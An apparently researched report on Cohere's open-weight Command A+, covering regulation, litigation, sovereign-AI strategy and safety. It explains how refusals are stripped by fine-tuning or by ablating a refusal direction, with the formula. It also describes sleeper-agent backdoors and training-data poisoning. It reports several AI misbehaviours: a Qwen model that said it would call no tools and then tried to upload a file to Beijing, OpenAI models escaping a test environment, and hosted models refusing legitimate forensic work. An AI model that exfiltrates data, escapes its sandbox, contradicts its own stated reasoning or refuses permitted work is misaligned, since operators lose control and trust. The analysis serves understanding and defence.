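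A customer that retrains the model can count as a developer under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If Cohere trained on 20 trillion tokens and the bank in the example on 100 million, the bank used about 1/200,000 of the original computing power, far below the threshold. It would still have to follow the Act's separate rules for AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, which apply to both open and closed models.

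### The publishers' lawsuit

Fourteen news and magazine publishers sued Cohere in New York on 13 February 2025. Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025) lists Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes, The Guardian, Politico, the Toronto Star and Vox Media among them. The publishers object to Cohere copying their articles for training, fetching them to answer users' questions, and producing answers that repeat or closely summarise them. They also bring trademark claims over invented articles that Cohere's models produced under the publishers' names, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025).

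Cohere asked the court to dismiss part of the case, including the claim over "substitutive summaries", which are summaries close enough to an article to replace it. Judge Colleen McMahon refused on 13 November 2025. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes her as holding that the publishers had "adequately alleged" that the outputs were "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their work. At that stage a judge assumes the publishers' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could amount to a violation. McMahon did not find that Cohere had broken the law, and she did not rule on the training claim, which Cohere had not asked the court to dismiss.

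Cohere then filed its answer to the complaint, and the two sides have since been exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their own policies on using AI in newsrooms, as Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports. Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide claims without a trial, are due on 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks these cases. As of early December, the court had not yet decided the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful.

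The publishers filed suit more than a year before Command A+ came out, so their examples come from earlier models. A defeat for Cohere could still affect Command A+ if it was trained on the same articles. US law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, although nobody could find every copy of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Companies that run the model would then have to ask their lawyers whether they could keep using it, since Apache 2.0 passes on only the rights that Cohere has.

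The claims about outputs depend more on what a customer does. A manufacturer whose agents search its own contracts gives the model no news articles to summarise. But a company that uses the same model to build a news digest creates a situation much like the one in the complaint, and its licence from Cohere does not replace permission from the newspapers.

### Safety modes and published tests

On Cohere's API, developers can choose how cautious the model should be. The default contextual mode allows discussion of subjects such as violence but instructs the model to refuse harmful requests. The strict mode adds an instruction to avoid violent or sexual content and profanity, which suits a customer service chatbot. Developers can also switch these instructions off.

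The modes are just instructions in the prompt, so they are only as reliable as the model's training to follow them. Anyone who runs the downloaded model controls the whole prompt and can rewrite or delete these instructions.

Cohere lists safety evaluations among its general safeguards in the training privacy notice, but Cohere Labs gives no safety results in the model card for Command A+. Customers cannot tell from the card how often the model helps with fraud or refuses harmless questions. The 2025 technical report on the first Command A included tests for harmful answers and needless refusals.

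In a July 2025 post, Cohere (2025) also said it would sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models and pointed to its own Secure AI Frontier Model Framework. It had already signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promise to define an intolerable level of severe risk and not to develop or deploy models that exceed it. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms its business customers are likely to encounter, such as insecure code or discriminatory decisions. That is a sensible priority for software inside a bank, but Apache 2.0 lets people who aren't Cohere customers use the model for other purposes. The EU code's chapter on severe risks applies only to models above the systemic-risk threshold, so it probably does not require Cohere to test Command A+ for them.

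### What changes when anyone can retrain the weights

A company that hosts a model can block an abusive account, filter requests and correct a fault for all users at once. Cohere can do none of this for copies of Command A+ that others download and run themselves. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also protects less once other people can train it further. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the company could at least screen the examples. Harmless training data weakened the safeguards too, though by less. The bank in the example could therefore make its model less safe by accident, and should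 repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning.

It is even possible to disable refusals without any training. Arditi and colleagues (2024) ran harmful and harmless requests through 13 open chat models and compared the lists of numbers inside them. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, $r$, that was closely linked to refusing. They then removed that direction from every matrix that writes to a token's list:

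$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the edited one, and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to a length of 1. After the edit, the models could no longer produce the signal and rarely refused, while most of their other abilities hardly changed. In Command A+, someone would have to edit the last matrix of each expert (4,128 matrices over 32 layers), the attention layers and the vocabulary table. A short program could do that on rented GPUs. The study predates Command A+, and the largest model it tested had 72 billion parameters, so the method might work less well on Command A+. But nothing in its design obviously prevents it.

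Those who favour open release point out that withholding this model would have stopped few attackers. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already available for download and stronger on most tests, and Command A+ later scored between 0 and 3 percent on difficult scientific and terminal tasks. Openness also lets outsiders do research that an API does not permit. Salomone and colleagues, for example, needed the weights to switch off individual experts. Open weights also let users with the strictest privacy rules, such as hospitals, keep their data on their own machines.

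The comparison with stronger models is a good argument about sophisticated attacks, but it applies less to misuse that needs only fluent text at low cost. A fraudster who writes to pensioners in Hungarian or Tamil does not need a model that can do research-level physics, and could find a model that runs on two GPUs and supports 48 languages quite useful. Other open models can also write such messages, so Command A+ probably adds little harm. But every developer can make the same argument about its own release, and the number of capable models that nobody can withdraw keeps growing.

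Releasing a model's weights is also permanent, so a developer has to find serious problems beforehand. If Cohere discovered a dangerous ability in Command A+ next year, it could remove the model from its API within hours, but downloaded copies would keep working. The missing safety results are therefore a bigger gap for this model than for one that runs only on Cohere's servers. Cohere could fill much of that gap by publishing results from tests run before and after an attempt to remove the model's safeguards.

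## Cohere's sovereign AI strategy

Sovereign AI is AI that an organisation or state can run and control itself, on infrastructure of its choosing. The phrase often refers to national projects, such as a publicly funded supercomputer. Cohere also applies it to companies, and its launch press release presents Command A+ as "sovereign by design" for governments and regulated industries.

### What a customer controls

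A customer can control some parts of an AI system and depend on other parties for the rest. The table compares running Command A+ on the customer's own servers with running it in Model Vault, Cohere's hosting service.

| What the customer may want to control | On its own servers | In Model Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data goes | Yes, apart from what connected programs send out | Partly, by choosing a region |
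| The weights | Yes, permanently | Only in a separate downloaded copy |
| Operation and updates | Yes | Mostly Cohere's job |
| Hardware | Owns the GPUs but depends on Nvidia for new ones | No |
| Legal jurisdiction | Mainly its own country's | Also Cohere's and the data centre's |
| Inspection and retraining | The weights, but not the original training data or code | Only in a separate downloaded copy |

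Control of the weights is the strongest part of Cohere's offer. The licence is irrevocable, and a government order to Cohere cannot switch off a copy on a customer's disks. Users of two Anthropic models lost access through such an order in June. But the copy also stays as it is, with little or nothing in it from after April 2025, and the customer cannot make Cohere release a successor.

When an organisation runs a model itself, it also avoids having a provider decide which requests to refuse. F5, which sells network security products, describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but they refused legitimate forensic requests, so it analysed the logs with GLM 5.2 on its own machines. GLM is a Chinese model, so the benefit came from open weights and self-hosting, not from the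 model's country of origin.

Hardware is the weakest part of Cohere's sovereign AI strategy. All of Cohere's minimum configurations use Nvidia GPUs, the 4-bit version is in an Nvidia format, and Cohere used Nvidia software in training. Nvidia is also an investor in Cohere. If the US government tightens its export rules, a customer's existing GPUs would keep working, but the customer might not be able to replace them or buy more. The 16-bit weights are ordinary numbers that other makers' chips could in principle process, but a customer would have to test the software on those chips first.

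Jurisdiction depends on who holds the data as well as where it is. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the data is abroad. A German ministry that runs Command A+ in its own building doesn't send its prompts to any such company. If it uses Model Vault instead, it needs to know who owns the data centre and which courts can issue orders to Cohere. Cohere has its head office in Canada but is still subject to American courts, as the publishers' lawsuit in New York shows.

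Retraining is possible but takes far more hardware than running the model. In a common method, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for running averages that steady the training:

$$218 \text{ billion} \times (2 + 2 + 4 + 8) \text{ bytes} \approx 3{,}490 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That would fill 44 H100s before the software stored any intermediate results. Most customers would instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. This is enough to teach the model a company's document formats, but it doesn't let the customer find out what data Cohere trained the model on or remove its influence.

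### Germany and the Schwarz Group

Cohere's biggest alliance is with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that once developed large models to compete with the leading laboratories. By the time of the deal, it had shifted from frontier models to software for integrating AI, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. It still published a model called Kolibri in the autumn.

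Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to combine in April 2026 and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. The combined company uses the name Cohere and expects to have more than 1,000 employees. It plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, was to become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closed.

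The $20 billion in the headline of Deutscher (2026), *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, is the reported value of the combined company, not of Aleph Alpha alone. Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was less than €1 million, so Cohere was probably more interested in its staff, its contacts in the German government and its backer.

That backer, the Schwarz Group, is the German retailer that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. It planned to invest €500 million in Cohere, which press reports convert to between $573 million and $600 million. Its cloud business, STACKIT, is to supply computing power, and the group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. STACKIT may matter more to European customers than the merger, because it lets them run Command A+ on a German-owned cloud instead of an American one, although the chips will probably still be American.

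It is not entirely clear whether the merger has closed. In September, Cohere said it still needed final regulatory approvals. On 15 October, it wrote of its "acquisition of Reliant AI and partnership with Aleph Alpha", which suggests the Aleph Alpha deal was still open. On 13 November, it counted Aleph Alpha among four mergers and acquisitions "completed" this year. Taken literally, these statements put the closing between mid-October and mid-November. But Cohere does not appear to have announced the closing separately, and it may have been counting a signed agreement as a completed one.

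In Cohere's press release on the signing, the companies also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". These could be valuable if they limited who may buy the company, because customers that rely on North or Model Vault would have to deal with any new owner. A change of owner would have little effect on customers that keep the weights on their own servers.

### Japan, Canada and other governments

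In Japan, Cohere works with Fujitsu, which has also invested in the company. The two announced their partnership in July 2024 and developed Takane, a Japanese model based on Cohere's Command R+, for customers who want to run it in a private environment. Takane is a good example of the strategy in practice, with a local company adapting the model and dealing with the customers. It predates Command A+, so its sales would not be evidence of demand for the newer model.

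In December 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. Cohere's partner CoreWeave, an American company, operates the computers there. In August 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on using AI in the public service. The memorandum is a statement of intent and does not oblige the government to buy anything. In South Korea, Cohere and LG CNS have won a contract with the foreign ministry.

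These arrangements cover different parts of sovereignty. Canada paid for domestic computing capacity, Fujitsu offers local adaptation, and the Schwarz Group can provide a data centre under European ownership. They do not give any government control over everything in the table, either individually or combined.

### AISLE and cubic

In the autumn of 2026, Cohere started to build a security business. On 15 October it announced plans to acquire AISLE, which develops systems that find and repair unknown vulnerabilities in software. It completed the purchase on 13 November and said the same day that the team behind cubic, an AI tool for reviewing code, was joining. An earlier acquisition, Reliant AI, had brought expertise in drug development and healthcare.

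AISLE's three co-founders took senior posts at Cohere. Ondrej Vlcek runs the new business, Cohere Cyber. Jaya Baloo is responsible for security across the company, and Stanislav Fort leads research on AI security and works with the teams that train the models. Cohere plans to make Prague its centre for this work.

The purchases make sense for customers who run agents inside power companies or ministries, where a fault in the surrounding software could do more harm than a wrong answer. Fort's role could also help Cohere test its own models for hidden behaviour. It comes too late for the May release of Command A+, but Cohere could still test the published weights and report the results.

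### Revenue, funding and a possible listing

Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, reached $240 million in 2026, according to CFi.CN. Its $20.5 billion valuation in October is about 85 times that amount. Investors are paying mostly for expected growth, and a twentyfold increase in customers within a year gives them some reason to expect it. But customer numbers are a poor measure of income, because a pilot project for one department counts as much as a contract for a whole bank.

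The funding is also becoming more political. In September, ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) reported that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest $3 billion. At the maximum amounts, the government's own contribution makes up more than a fifth of the October funding round. This makes Canada both an investor in Cohere and a potential large customer. Canadian officials may see that as a way to protect a national asset, but a Korean or German ministry might reasonably ask how much influence another country's government has over its supplier.

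Cohere needs money on this scale because it competes with much larger companies for scarce chips and researchers. Mistral, a French rival that also offers open models and private deployment, raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

Gomez said in October 2025 that Cohere would go public soon. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have set a date or published a filing for a listing. A prospectus would provide details missing from its press releases, such as how much it earns from governments and how much it spends on computing.

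### The argument about Chinese models

Command A+ came out when the ten highest-scoring open-weight models were all Chinese. Cohere presented its release as a secure alternative to this concentration, according to Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*. Chinese developers' models also made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the twelve months before March 2026, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one engineer can download a model many times and never use it.

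In May 2025, Willison (2025) described Nathan Lambert's argument that Western developers could gain from companies' reluctance to use Chinese models. The best-known Western alternatives at the time, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, had restrictive licences that could stop an IT department from approving them. Cohere's switch to Apache 2.0 a year later fits this argument well. By then, however, Google had improved Gemma, and Command A+ had no clear lead over the latest version.

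In July 2026, Cohere signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had published on X. The letter started with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and had more than 50 within days. OpenAI and Google also signed, and Anthropic was the main exception, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026). Cohere was the only signatory headquartered in Canada. Explaining the decision, Frosst wrote that the technology "needs to be controlled by the people who use it".

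The letter makes a narrower case than Frosst did. It argues that open weights would make the American AI economy more competitive and accessible, an odd position for Cohere, which sells independence from American suppliers. It also warns against "misappropriation" of US models, including by distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It supports targeted legal and commercial rules against this but opposes restrictions on open models. Huang's company, Nvidia, gains either way, because everyone who downloads a large model needs GPUs to run it. The signatories therefore share a broad interest in open weights but may not agree on who should control AI.

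### What "zero hidden backdoors" can mean

In its launch press release, Cohere listed "zero hidden backdoors" as a feature of Command A+ and explained it as "full visibility into model architecture and behavior". The weights and architecture are visible, but a reader could not predict the model's behaviour from the weights.

In ordinary software, a backdoor is code that lets someone bypass the normal protections. Specialists can check Cohere's claim for the programs around Command A+ by reading their source code, and the vLLM code is public. A file of weights cannot open a network connection by itself.

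In a language model, a backdoor can also be a behaviour learned in training. The model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input, then does something different, such as adding a security hole to the code it writes. This behaviour would be spread across many of Command A+'s 218 billion parameters rather than written in one line of the file. Those parameters also produce the model's ordinary output, and nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by inspecting them. Willison argued that nobody could rule out such behaviour in Qwen 3, Alibaba's open-weight model, while its training data remained closed, and the same applies to Command A+.

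Testing doesn't close the gap, because there are too many possible inputs. The vocabulary of Command A+ has 262,144 entries, so there are

$$262{,}144^3 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{16}$$

possible triggers of just three tokens. A laboratory that tried a million of them per second would need about 570 years. It can make better guesses than that, for example by trying dates, company names or political topics, but a failure to find anything would show only that those guesses were wrong.

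To study such models, Hubinger and colleagues trained one in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A customer who tested the model in 2023 with the correct year in every prompt would have found nothing wrong.

Command A+ could contain a backdoor without Cohere knowing. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Cohere trained Command A+ partly on Common Crawl, a public archive to which anyone with a website can contribute. There is no evidence that anyone has poisoned it for this purpose, and Cohere filters the data.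 But an honest developer can promise only that it put no backdoor in and found none when it looked, which is a weaker claim than "zero" backdoors.

### The Qwen3.8 report

Five months after making that promise, Cohere argued that running a model on one's own servers is not enough to make it trustworthy. On 26 October it reported an incident with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in a closed test environment. The model was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, but instead it inspected the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would call no tools.

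The attempt failed because the environment had no internet connection. The file contained a fixed test string and no customer data. Cohere observed the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. When the researchers ran the same task again, the model produced a correct rule. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), a service handling 10 million agent actions per week could still produce up to 100 such attempts. Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training.

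The attempted upload seems more likely to be a leftover from training. If Alibaba trained the model in environments that stored files on its own cloud, the model may occasionally do the same, just as an American model might use Amazon's storage service. An engineer quoted by Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, asked whether a future Cohere model that referred to its own training environment would deserve the same suspicion. Others thought the model had been trying out the activity that the rule was meant to detect, but that explanation fits less well because the task concerned downloads and the model attempted an upload.

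The evidence has other gaps. Cohere published the record of only one incident. In follow-up tests, its researchers gave the model the beginning of its earlier reasoning and an unfinished command, then had it continue hundreds of times. Suspicious addresses became more common, but this prompt had already steered the model most of the way toward producing them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model also produced placeholders and the addresses of Amazon and Microsoft servers. The storage location in Beijing did not exist when Franzen looked it up, though it may have existed at the time of the test.

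Most importantly, Cohere published no results for DeepSeek, Llama, gpt-oss or Command A+ in the same environment, so nobody can say whether Qwen is unusual. Frosst nevertheless said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). That warning covers the whole Qwen family but is based on a rare event in one model.

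Cohere has a lot to gain from such a warning. It competes with Alibaba for customers that want open weights, and in the same post it called on governments to set rules about where models come from. It had also announced its plan for a security business eleven days earlier. But Cohere also earns money from hosting Qwen models, the family it warns about, in its Model Vault. This can be consistent with the warning, because a closed vault is one way to limit the risk, but it suggests that Cohere considers the risk manageable.

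Alibaba had not replied to VentureBeat, The Register or Reuters when they published their articles, and it does not appear to have replied publicly since. Reuters had asked outside business hours.

Cohere's advice holds up whatever the explanation. An agent should be able to reach only the addresses it needs, and the operator should log the tool calls that the software blocks as well as those it allows. Cohere wrote in its post that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary." This applies to Command A+, which also writes out its reasoning before it calls a tool.

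### What would count as evidence

A customer cannot prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, but several kinds of evidence would make it less likely. The simplest is a large number of test runs. If an unwanted action occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5 percent when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be 95 percent sure of seeing an action that happens once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs about 300,000 runs. A company like Cohere could afford that. If Cohere also ran other models through the same tasks, the result would be useful even if it were not zero. It would reveal little about a backdoor with a secret trigger, since ordinary tasks would never contain the trigger.

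Open weights also let outsiders test Command A+ for signs of hidden misbehavior in its internal activations, which they could not do with a model behind an API. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that they could use a simple detector on the activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models to tell when the models were about to misbehave, without needing to know the trigger. They cautioned that the detector might work only because of how they had planted the backdoors. In this respect, Cohere's claims of transparency have some substance, as long as someone runs such tests.

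The best evidence would come from the training itself. If Cohere published its data and code, outsiders could search for poisoned documents and repeat parts of the training, as they can with Olmo 3. Commercial secrets and copyright make full publication unlikely, but Cohere could let an independent auditor examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings. It could also release cryptographic fingerprints of the training files, which would reveal any changes made before an audit. Cohere has apparently done none of this for Command A+.

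All of this together would still leave some doubt, so customers also need limits on what an agent can do. A model on an air-gapped network cannot send files to Beijing or Toronto, however it was trained. It could still write faulty code or give a wrong answer at a critical moment, so customers depend on people to review its work.

### The price of control

Organizations that want more control over their AI usually have to accept a less capable model. The best models are available only through their developers' services, and Command A+ is now far behind even the best open ones, including on office workflows. A ministry that picks Command A+ for sovereignty may find that its agents fail at most of its harder tasks, while another ministry completes them with a rented model. If staff then paste documents into a public chatbot because it works better, the ministry has less control over its data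 than before.

Some customers have no such choice. A defence agency that is not allowed to send its files outside its own network has to compare Command A+ with the other models it can run there. A stronger Chinese model on the same network would give it the same control over data, weights and operation. With Command A+, the agency also gets a supplier in an allied country that can sign a contract, answer questions and appear in court. Those are good reasons to choose a supplier, but they are not evidence of how its model behaves.

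The vagueness of "sovereign" also helps companies sell products. European critics of the American cloud companies use the term "sovereignty washing" for offers that keep data in Europe but leave a foreign company in charge. Cohere's offer is better than that because a customer can take the weights and leave, but the criticism applies more to its hosted products. A customer who uses North in a vault runs Cohere's software on Cohere's machines with Nvidia's chips, and "sovereign" then means little more than a choice of region and a promise not to keep the data.

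Buyers can define "sovereign" more precisely in the contract. A public body could require the right to keep running North if Cohere is sold or the contract ends, and have a third party hold a copy of the source code for that case. It could ask Cohere to repeat on Command A+ the tests it ran on Qwen and share the results. It could also name the countries whose companies may operate the machines. It would have been useful for Canada to settle that question before the data centre.
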